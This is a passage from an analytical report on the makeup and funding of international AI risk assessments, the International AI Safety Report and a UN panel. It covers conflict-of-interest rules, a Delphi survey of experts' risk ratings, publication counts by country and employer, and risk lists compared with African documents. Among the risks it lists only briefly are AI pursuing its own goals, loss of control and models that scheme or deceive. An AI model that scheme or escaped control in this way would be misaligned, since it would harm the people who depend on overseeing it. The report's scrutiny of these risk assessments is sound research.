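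LawZero, the chair's non-profit, began at Mila and, according to its launch announcement, has Mila as its operating partner. Mila also supplies over a third of the Report's secretariat and employs one of the writers. The overlap could simply be a matter of convenience, because Bengio founded Mila and knows its staff.

### Philanthropies behind the writers' employers

Ten think tanks and non-profits employ 11 of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition. Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025) gives far more to AI safety work than any other philanthropy, so it is a natural first place to look for shared funders.

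Open Philanthropy has made grants to at least three of the ten organisations: Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI. Together they employ three of the 11 writers. The number of grantees could be higher, because the other seven organisations are unclassified. These are the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Demos, Forethought, the KIRA Center and SaferAI.

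A full count would also need to separate main funders from minor ones. A young organisation may depend on a single grant for most of its salaries, while a grant to Carnegie, which is over a century old and works on subjects from nuclear weapons to African politics, may pay for one project. Counting employers also misses grants to individuals and university labs, and the same philanthropies may well support some of the 14 writers at universities.

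A funder who worries about human extinction will mostly choose to support people who already worry about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many grants, says its funders' priorities "play a guiding role" in its recommendations, although its assessors may choose projects outside those priorities.

Funding can affect who joins an expert body without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 50 researchers study loss of control and another 50 study faulty welfare algorithms, and a foundation pays 20 of the first group to work on their topic full time. A few years later, those 20 will have published more than their colleagues and will have more time to spare. A chair looking for experienced writers will find more candidates who know about loss of control, and may recruit them for good reasons.

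Philanthropic funding has benefits as well as distorting effects. Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, argues that commercial uses of AI get more attention than its effects on society because industry pays for so much of the research. Philanthropies can pay for work that companies have little reason to fund, including criticism of the companies themselves. Without that money, the Report might have had to choose between academics with little time and company employees with a much more direct interest in the findings. But a few large philanthropies with similar views will probably pick a narrower set of neglected topics than many small ones would.

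### What a funding tie can't show

A grant record shows that the recipient had an interest, and perhaps that the funder helped someone work on a topic full time, but it can't show that the funding changed a report's wording. That would take an earlier draft, a request or comment from the funder, and some sign that the writers changed the text because of it. The funding records for the Report and the UN Panel contain none of these.

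It is also hard to say which findings a funder would want. In medicine the answer is usually obvious, since a drug company gains when a study finds that its drug works, and researchers have measured the effects of such financial ties. An investor in Anthropic could gain or lose from a finding that frontier models are very dangerous. The finding could lead to strict rules that cost the company money, or to rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. It could also make the company's products seem impressively powerful.

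Omidyar Network illustrates the difficulty. It might prefer a report that was kind to large AI companies because it is a shareholder, but it is also a philanthropy. Its statement about Anthropic says it promotes corporate governance that serves more people than just shareholders. The Panel's preliminary report warns that a few companies' control over AI could undermine democratic accountability. That warning goes against Omidyar Network's financial interest and fits its philanthropic aims, but many people with no connection to the organization share the concern.

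### Disclosure rules at other bodies

Other scientific bodies deal with members' interests in quite different ways. Tucker and colleagues compare three of them.

| Body | How members disclose interests | Who could check a member's shares |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU | Individual forms in a searchable public database | Anyone |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure of members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Readers, as far as the published disclosures go |
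| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Confidential individual forms, reviewed by a standing committee | The committee |

Tucker and colleagues prefer the first system for the UN Panel because the Panel warns about concentrated power. The European Commission already uses a similar system for the EU's AI panel. Under such a system, readers of the preliminary report, including journalists at Byline Times, could have looked up whether any of its authors owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

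Publishing declarations also has drawbacks, because panel members are unpaid volunteers and some good candidates may not want strangers to read about their savings. The climate panel's confidential forms protect members' privacy, and people may be more candid on them, but outsiders have to trust the committee. Disclosure alone also doesn't remove a conflict. Tucker and colleagues therefore ask for a standing committee with recusal rules, under which members would step aside from topics in which they have a stake. For example, a Meta employee might sit out the drafting of a passage on Meta's models. But if such a rule applied to everyone who has ever had a grant from an AI company, a panel made up mostly of computer scientists could have very few people left to write about frontier AI.

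At the climate panel, an assembly of all member governments decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN Panel has no such assembly, and its members may have to write their own.

Members promise to take no instructions from governments or any "other source", so they may not let Google or Omidyar Network tell them what to write. But the promise doesn't cover interests, so a member could own a large number of Anthropic shares without breaking it.

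## Expert surveys: who answered and which risks they ranked highest

Surveys can show which risks experts take most seriously, while membership lists and funding records show only who could have influenced a report. In the most detailed recent survey, published in June 2026, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions in several rounds and may change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses.

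The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But about four in five of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and only two people were from Africa.

### How the study worked

To qualify, people needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI research lab, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Almost everyone had the job experience, and 84% met both criteria. These are sensible tests of expertise, but they favour people in countries where such jobs exist. A union organiser in Nairobi who has represented data labellers for years would probably not have qualified.

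The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and invited colleagues whom participants nominated. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 took part. The rest of the panel, roughly 40%, must have come through a public sign-up form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

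The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, other people's written comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. Some then moved their ratings closer to the group's, while others chose not to, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

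The 24 categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks that belongs to the same research programme. Participants could comment on the categories but not add new ones. Payment for developing countries' data, which Danish wanted the UN Panel to study, has no category of its own, so participants could not rank it separately.

Participants rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are in the table.

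| Level | Deaths | Direct financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

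The study's best-known results are the probabilities of the top level of harm, which is hard for a disaster in a small or poor country to reach. An event that destroyed a tenth of Kenya's annual output would cost roughly $12 billion. That falls between severe and catastrophic, because the scale has a gap from $10 billion to $100 billion. An authoritarian takeover of one country counts only as severe. The researchers knew about the gap, which they created when they raised the catastrophic threshold because some existing harms already exceeded the old one.

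### Who answered

| Region | Share of those who gave a region | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 43.1% | 91 |
| Europe | 36.0% | 76 |
| Asia | 8.1% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7.1% | 15 |
| Middle East | 2.8% | 6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.4% | 3 |
| Africa | 0.9% | 2 |
| Other | 0.5% | 1 |
| Total | 100% | 211 |

These percentages are based on 211 answers, so the regions of the other 61 experts are unknown. North America and Europe would account for at least 61% of the full panel, even if all 61 lived elsewhere. Africa's share is less certain. It would be 0.7% if none of the 61 were African, and well above 0.9% if ten were. Africa's representation ratio relative to population is about 0.05 among the known answers, close to the 0.04 for all regions outside Europe and North America among the 2026 Report's writers.

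Of the 227 panel members whose type of employer is known, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Twelve worked for governments and nine (4.0%) for frontier AI companies. The nine company employees can't have changed the averages much. If they had all given a risk a zero chance of causing catastrophe and everyone else had given it 20%, the average would still have been above 19%.

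The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to the paper, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the bank's employees are among the paper's roughly 190 authors, many of whom took part as experts. A bank has an obvious interest in how vulnerable finance is to AI, which the study asked about. Finance ranked among the three most vulnerable sectors, but two people could hardly have caused that result.

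### Which risks came out on top

Experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 for eight of the 24 risks. A few of the figures are from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade press article about the study.

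| Risk | No new mitigation | With mitigation | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 80 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 34 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 13% | 7% | 71 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 11% | 11% | 66 |

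Without new mitigation, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10%. With mitigation, five remain above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Only the first two are typical frontier AI dangers. The panel came mostly from rich countries, and critics of such panels might not have expected it to rate the other three so highly.

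That finding is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Only 34 specialists rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, and people who specialise in a problem often think it is serious, so the high rating is weak evidence of what the other 238 experts think. Some fairly ordinary economic changes also meet the financial threshold for a catastrophe. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future that went well overall. Such a loss is very different from a million deaths, even at the same 11% probability.

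The order within the table is also uncertain. Without mitigation, the 95% intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. With mitigation, the gap between inequality (11%) and AI pursuing its own goals (9%) is probably too small to be meaningful. MIT Sloan warns against combining the probabilities into one figure because the risk categories overlap.

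All 272 experts also named their top three concerns among the 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). PPC Land wrongly reports that fraud came first. Environmental harm was not in the top five. These answers are a better guide to the whole panel, and they show little agreement, since nearly three quarters of the experts did not choose even the top-ranked risk.

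In written comments, some participants raised concerns common in poorer countries. One called the Global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the North. Another expected speakers of languages with little training data to suffer disproportionately, even with mitigation. The comments are anonymous, so we don't know whether either participant was from a poorer country, but at least some of those countries' concerns were represented.

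### Giving African answers more weight

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Suppose the two African respondents together received 18% of the weight, roughly Africa's share of the world's population. Each would then count for 9% of the result, and the other 209 respondents would share the remaining 82%.

The usual measure of what this costs is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise average:

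$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.09^2 + 209 \times (0.82/209)^2} \approx 51$$

Here $w$ is the weight of each answer, and the weights add up to 1. The effective sample falls from 211 to about 51, which doubles the margin of error. Weighting every region by its population would reduce the effective sample to fewer than 30, because only 23 people would represent Asia and the Middle East and only three would represent Latin America.

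The result would depend heavily on which two African respondents happened to answer, because each would count as much as 23 of the others. If one of them changed a rating from 10% to 50%, the panel's average would rise by 3.6 percentage points, more than enough to change which risks stay above 10% after mitigation.

Weighting only gives more influence to answers the survey already has. If both African respondents were, say, computer scientists at well-funded universities, their views would count for more, but the views of Congolese miners or Ghanaian civil servants would still be missing. For many of the risks, there may be no African answer to weight. About one expert in eight rated environmental harm, so if the two African respondents chose their fields as everyone else did, there is a 77% chance that neither rated it.

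The Delphi method may also have influenced the African participants' answers, because before the second and third rounds they saw charts in which about four fifths of the answers came from North America and Europe. If this moved them towards the majority, giving their final answers more weight would partly give the majority's opinion more weight. Giving more weight to their first-round answers would be better, but there would still be only two African participants.

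### Do employer and country predict concern?

The study's published results compare risks, industries and the groups that might suffer or prevent harm, but not experts by region or employer. Most regions had too few respondents for a useful comparison. Judging by the interval for weapons and cyberattacks, individual experts' answers had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. The average for two African respondents would therefore have a margin of error of about 40 points either way, and the average for the 17 Asian respondents about 14 points, if all of them had rated the risk. Only North America and Europe had a reasonable number of respondents.

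An older and smaller survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), did compare employers. It invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 safety practices, such as outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The practices were for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

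| Employer | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AGI companies | 1.54 |
| Civil society | 1.36 |
| Academia | 1.16 |

Company employees were the most supportive of the practices, perhaps the opposite of what people who worry about industry influence would predict. This doesn't show that they were the most worried about AI risk. Companies already followed or planned many of the practices, so their staff may partly have been approving of their own employers. Academics may also have thought that some of the practices were irrelevant.

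The evidence for the difference is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests. The test statistic is far too large for a comparison of 51 people, so Schuett and colleagues seem to have treated the 2,285 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 50 of them. They found no significant difference between employers on any single practice. They also found no significant difference by gender, and they did not ask about country.

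Surveys of the public compare countries using much larger samples than expert surveys do. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. Concern varied by country, but not simply with national wealth, since Americans were closer to Brazilians than to South Koreans.

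Pew's question measures general unease, not which risks people would put first. Two countries could be equally worried, one about jobs and the other about weapons. The public also differs from AI experts in the same country, so these results can't replace the missing African answers in the Delphi study. But the results make it risky to assume that experts from unrepresented countries would have answered as the Americans and Europeans did.

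### People who appear on more than one list

When a survey ranks a risk highly and an expert body gives the same risk a chapter, the agreement is weaker than independent confirmation if some of the same people contributed to both.

At least five of the Delphi study's authors have also written for the Report. Bengio and colleagues list four of them, Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray and Jessica Newman, among the writers of the November 2025 update, which came out in the month of the study's last round. Bucknall also worked on Bengio and colleagues' October 2025 update. The fifth, Kwan Yee Ng, is a writer of the 2026 edition. The May 2024 version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), lists Ng and Casper as contributors.

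None of the study's named participants is listed as a senior adviser in the International AI Safety Report 2026. At least one member of the UN Panel, Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton, is an author of the study. Two other participants, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Jimena Viveros, served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel. Experts from the British and South Korean governments' AI safety institutes also took part, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. These counts are minimums because some participants chose to remain anonymous.

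Five people are less than 2% of the Delphi panel, so removing them would barely change its averages. They matter more on the 2026 edition's writing team, which has only 33 members. But indirect connections are probably more important than this direct overlap, because colleagues read each other's drafts, attend the same conferences and tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the study's authors work at Concordia AI, Ng's employer in Beijing, and another five are from the Oxford initiative that proposed a design for the UN Panel.

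A standard formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of a large panel. If the answers of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ experts provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{ind}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.05 between their answers, 272 experts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Recruiting more people from the same network would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 20 in this case. The real correlation is unknown, and experts may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. But a much smaller survey of people with no connection to the Report, the UN Panel or their members' employers could be a better check on either body's list of risks than surveying another few hundred experts from the same network.

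## Publication counts: where research on AI safety and bias is written

The Report and the UN Panel mostly summarise published research, so even a panel with balanced membership can end up relying on evidence that comes largely from a few countries and employers. Members can choose among studies but can't fill every gap. If nobody has measured how often Kenyan welfare software wrongly cuts off payments, a panel with ten Kenyan members can say little more than that the evidence is missing. Experts who have never met may also agree because they have read the same papers.

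### Bias research by country

A team based mainly in Nepal collected 692 papers on AI bias, all but one from 2015 or later, and recorded where each paper's authors worked (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Whose fairness?*). Researchers at American institutions were first author of 337 papers, or 48.7%, followed by China with 51, the UK with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20. The United States' share of the papers is about 12 times its share of the world's population, while India's is less than 0.2 times its population share.

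To measure how unequal the whole distribution is, the team used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of first-authored papers from country $i$, $n$ is the number of countries and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of papers per country. The coefficient is 0 if every country has the same number and close to 1 if one country has nearly all of them. For the 52 countries in the sample it is 0.78. The countries have an average of about 13 papers each, but two countries picked at random differ by about 21 papers on average.

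This figure excludes countries with no papers. Including them, for a total of 193 countries, would raise it to about 0.94. The coefficient also gives Iceland and India the same weight, so it would be well above zero even if every country published the same number of papers per person. It is most useful for comparing fields or years when the list of countries stays the same.

The American share is highest, at 58.3%, among the 319 papers on general fairness, which supply definitions and methods that other areas reuse. It is 45.2% in health and averages about 38% across the other three topics. Shrestha and colleagues worry that a definition of fairness developed for American conditions will spread to places where it doesn't fit. In earlier work in Nepal, they found biases in language models that tests from elsewhere did not fully capture. They acknowledge that the publication counts don't show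 how common this problem is.

An assessment that cites only well-known work will draw on far fewer than the 692 papers. The median paper has nine citations, while the three most cited have over 14,500 combined, more than a fifth of the total. All three had first authors working in the United States.

The sample probably exaggerates the imbalance. The team searched mainly English-language databases that cover journals and conferences in rich countries best, so they could easily have missed a study in Portuguese from a Brazilian regional journal. They expect wider coverage to change the size of the gap but not its direction, which seems right given how large the gap is.

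### First authors, all authors and fractions

Most computer science papers have several authors, often with different employers, so publication counts depend on the counting method. A hypothetical paper with five authors might have a first author at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, three at Google, and one at Makerere University in Kampala.

| Way of counting | Carnegie Mellon | Google | Makerere |
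|---|---|---|---|
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every author | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any author, once per institution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractions of a paper | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

First-author counts are a rough measure of who led the research, because the first author usually did most of the work. All-author counts measure participation and favor institutions with many authors on a paper. Giving every author full credit makes a minor contributor look equal to a leader, while dividing credit equally among authors assumes that they contributed equally. None of these methods shows who chose the question or paid for the work. The senior researcher who did so is often listed last.

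In general fairness research, Google leads the all-author count with 18.6% but has only 9.6% of the first-author count, behind Carnegie Mellon (15.8%) and Cornell (10.5%). Google's staff therefore seem to join many projects that university researchers lead. A company can still affect such a project, for example by supplying the data.

These percentages must be shares within a group of leading institutions, not shares of all papers. In graph-based fairness, the smallest of the five topics, the University of Virginia and Oxford together have 100% of the first-author count, although Chinese and German researchers each led about a tenth of the papers. Google's 9.6% would fit 11 papers out of 114, which is about 3% of the 319 papers on general fairness.

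Shrestha and colleagues also conclude that leadership is spread more evenly among institutions than participation, because the Gini coefficient is 0.39 for first authors and 0.59 for all authors. But the first-author figure leaves out 334 institutions that took part without leading a paper. Counting each of them as a zero raises it to about 0.68, which makes leadership more concentrated than participation.

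### AI safety research by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, publishes a similar count for AI safety. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, 21% of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. The table compares these figures with those for the bias papers. A paper counts for a country if it has at least one author there. The last column covers only highly cited articles.

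| Country | Bias papers | AI safety articles | Highly cited AI safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 4% | 6% |
| Germany | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| India | 4% | 4% | 2% |

On these figures, the United States accounts for a considerably larger share of bias research than of safety research. The comparison is rough because many of the safety articles probably have no country on record. The top ten countries' shares of safety articles add up to only 57%, even though the method counts an international paper more than once. The missing records should have less effect on the ratio between two countries. The United States has over six times as many bias papers as China, but less than twice as many safety articles.

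The American share also varies between editions of the data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500 articles. The newer edition lists only 11,829 American articles, even though it covers 2019 to 2024 and the field was growing fast. Some of the drop must therefore come from changes in the data or the method.

ETO trained a machine learning model to find the articles, using a deliberately broad definition that covers security and related concerns. A count of research on loss of control alone might show a much larger American share. A narrow count can also be circular. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection of safety papers with work from some individual authors and 35 chosen labs, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. That is a reasonable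 way to find safety papers, but counting them by country would largely reproduce the choice of labs.

A third source, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), shows China overtaking the United States in 2025, but the two countries' labels may have been swapped in one of the years. The report counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes both safety and bias, at six conferences. The US count fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. However, the US count halved in a year when the total grew by 19%, and swapping the labels in either year would show ordinary growth for both countries.

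Whatever the exact shares, American researchers produce a large part of the work on both AI safety and bias. A body that relies on American research may overlook caste discrimination, or bias in Nepali, because few of its sources cover them. But where research is written can't by itself explain why a body would put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms such as discrimination, because the body could have cited the plentiful American research on bias instead.

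Researchers' employers may explain their choice of topics better than their country does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies and six universities, all American. (It counts London-based Google DeepMind under Google, and Omidyar Network, a donor to the UN Panel, helped fund the study.) The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment, which means making models behave as intended, and on testing models before release. By March 2025, when the study period ended, only the universities were paying attention to ethics and bias.

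### What safety papers study

Counts by country don't show which harms the papers are about. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. It argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, and it states in advance which results would count against that argument.

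| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The number of safety papers overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025, but over the six years there were almost twice as many ethics papers. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The ethics papers also have large gaps. Only 42 of the 4,226 (1%) are mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, and 58 are mainly about labour, including the work of preparing data for AI models.

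A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek first classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, so that a later check could remove mistakes. This left 8,374 papers. A second DeepSeek model, with much longer instructions, then read those abstracts, dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, and recorded whether the rest mentioned social harm.

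To test the labels, Silva had a Google model, Gemma, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentions social harm, and equally often on whether safety or ethics is more than a side issue. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0.70 for social harm, where the models would agree about 50% of the time by chance. It is 0.46 for the side-issue question, because both models gave most papers the same answer and would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. The numbers of safety and ethics papers are therefore less certain than the harm percentages.

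One author also labelled the 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 73%. This check can't find errors that both models made, and the author had a stake in the result. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap. If 15% of the papers in each group had the wrong harm label, and every error widened the gap, the true figures would still be about 26% for safety and 63% for ethics.

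The definitions are a bigger problem than the coding. The instructions don't count catastrophic risk alone as social harm, so a paper on stopping terrorists from building a virus with AI could be coded as mentioning no harm to people. Ethics papers are by definition about harms to people and groups. The 11% and 78% show that safety papers mostly describe what models do and ethics papers describe who gets hurt, but they don't show that safety researchers care less about people.

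Part of the growth in safety papers may also come from how safety is defined. Attacks on language models count as safety, but attacks on narrow image recognition models count as reliability. As researchers moved from image models to chatbots, similar work would have moved into the safety group. The definition is also narrow. Silva's safety group included only 27% of 1,882 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classified as safety in an earlier study.

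Even in this narrow group, few papers focus on catastrophic risks. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that test a model's safeguards, and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about biological risks, dangerous capabilities, models that scheme or deceive, or ways to control them. An assessment that covered topics in proportion to the number of conference papers would cover privacy, with 949 papers, much more than any of these topics.

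A body that emphasises catastrophic risks must therefore get much of its evidence elsewhere. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and AI companies publish much of their safety testing in their own reports.

### Evidence from AI developers

No frontier AI company employs any of the Report's writers, but AI companies supply a large part of its evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put an asterisk next to each "industry-affiliated" reference, meaning one that comes from a for-profit AI company or has more than half of its authors working at one. Of the first 200 references in the 2026 edition, 75 (38%) have an asterisk.

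Sorted by headquarters, the 75 include roughly 54 from the United States, 12 from China, seven from other countries and two that are hard to place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic account for over 30. None of the 75 come from a company based in Africa or Latin America. The reference list doesn't give affiliations for the other 125, so coding them by country would mean looking up every author.

The true industry share is higher than 38% because several works listed as journal articles or papers in conference volumes lack an asterisk they should have. These include Google's paper introducing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback. None of the 75 works with an asterisk is listed in either category.

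However, the first 200 references come mostly from the background chapter on what AI models are and can do. Many of them only identify a model, and a company's own announcement is a good source for that. The chapters on risks may cite companies less often, although some of their main findings also depend on company evidence. The 2026 edition's summary of new developments cites AI companies' security analyses as evidence that AI has been used in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

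Tucker and colleagues make a similar criticism of the UN Panel, separate from their doubts about its choice of topics. The Panel's preliminary report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own models. Yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this.

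"Developer-adjacent" is a vague category. The best-known estimate of how long a task AI models can complete comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them, and the 2026 Report cites it without an asterisk. METR has often relied on companies for early access to models, but it doesn't sell models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate what they can do. Treating its work like a company's product announcement would mean discarding some of the best outside evidence.

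Assessors often have no good alternative to company evidence. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the developers have full records of how people use their models, how the models fail and what internal tests found. Developers' research is also cited far more often. Under fractional counting, the five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper on generative AI, compared with 22 for the six universities. Assessors looking for the most influential studies will therefore find many from companies, whatever country the assessors come from.

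Relying on developers' test results can affect which risks an assessment covers, even if every published result is correct. Silva notes that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. Companies therefore have more reason to test what a model knows about viruses than whether it treats job applicants unfairly, and assessors will find more test results on viruses.

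Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid some topics. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' occasional public disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and leave out harm from profitable uses, such as chatbots designed to be addictive. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed products, including persuasion, medical and financial uses, and copyright. The share for universities was only 6%, so independence from companies doesn't solve the problem if researchers can't get the data.

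Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI products, with legal protection for companies that share it. This would make assessments less dependent on developers, but not necessarily less American, because well-funded universities could probably use the data first and many of those are in the United States. A research centre in Kampala might need money, computing power and staff before access made much difference.

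## Comparing the risks named by differently composed bodies

If members' backgrounds shape a body's risk categories, differently composed bodies should list different risks. Five documents allow a rough check. Three are the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The other two come from groups based wholly or mostly in Africa. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a policy plan that the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by 25 researchers and practitioners, most of them at African institutions, describes the risks AI poses to the continent and proposes a five-point response.

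### Five lists of risks

In the table, "yes" means that a risk has its own heading or an entry in the document's list of risks, and "brief" means a mention without either. "Stressed" is a judgement about which risks a document puts first or returns to most often. The Report has no "stressed" entries because its risk sections all have the same rank. The last column covers only the summary, introduction and malicious-use pages of Segun and colleagues' paper, so a dash there is weak evidence that the paper omits a risk.

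| Risk | Report, 2025 | Report, 2026 | UN Panel, 2026 | African Union, 2024 | Segun and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, sexual deepfakes and other fake content | Yes | Yes | Stressed | Yes | – |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Yes | Yes | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Stressed | Yes | – |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Brief | – | – |
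| Unreliable output | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Stressed | – | Brief |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | – | Yes | Stressed | – |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stressed |
| Loss of human autonomy | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Gap in AI capacity between countries | Yes | – | Stressed | Yes | Stressed |
| Concentrated power, dependence on foreign firms | Yes | – | Stressed | Yes | Stressed |
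| Environmental damage | Yes | – | Yes | Stressed | Stressed |
| Loss of privacy, surveillance | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright infringement | Yes | – | Brief | Yes | – |
| Loss of languages, culture and indigenous knowledge | – | – | Stressed | Stressed | Brief |
| Military AI | – | – | Outside mandate | Yes | – |

Only manipulation and job losses appear in all five columns. Only the Report has a separate section on biological and chemical weapons. The UN Panel and the African Union give the most attention to the loss of languages and culture.

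The 2025 Report, whose writers worked mostly in North America and Europe, includes all but two of the risks in the African Union's column. This does not support the conclusion that experts in rich countries worry about catastrophes and African experts about everyday harms. The 2026 edition is the outlier, as the only one of the five without a heading or entry for environmental damage, privacy, concentrated power or the gap between countries.

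### The Report's change of scope

The list of risks in the Report changed a lot between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though Bengio chaired both, staff from the UK institute and Mila ran both secretariats, and nearly all the writers of both worked in Europe or North America. The 2025 edition, published by the UK government, has 13 sections on individual risks. The 2026 edition dropped six of these and added one on human autonomy, leaving eight.

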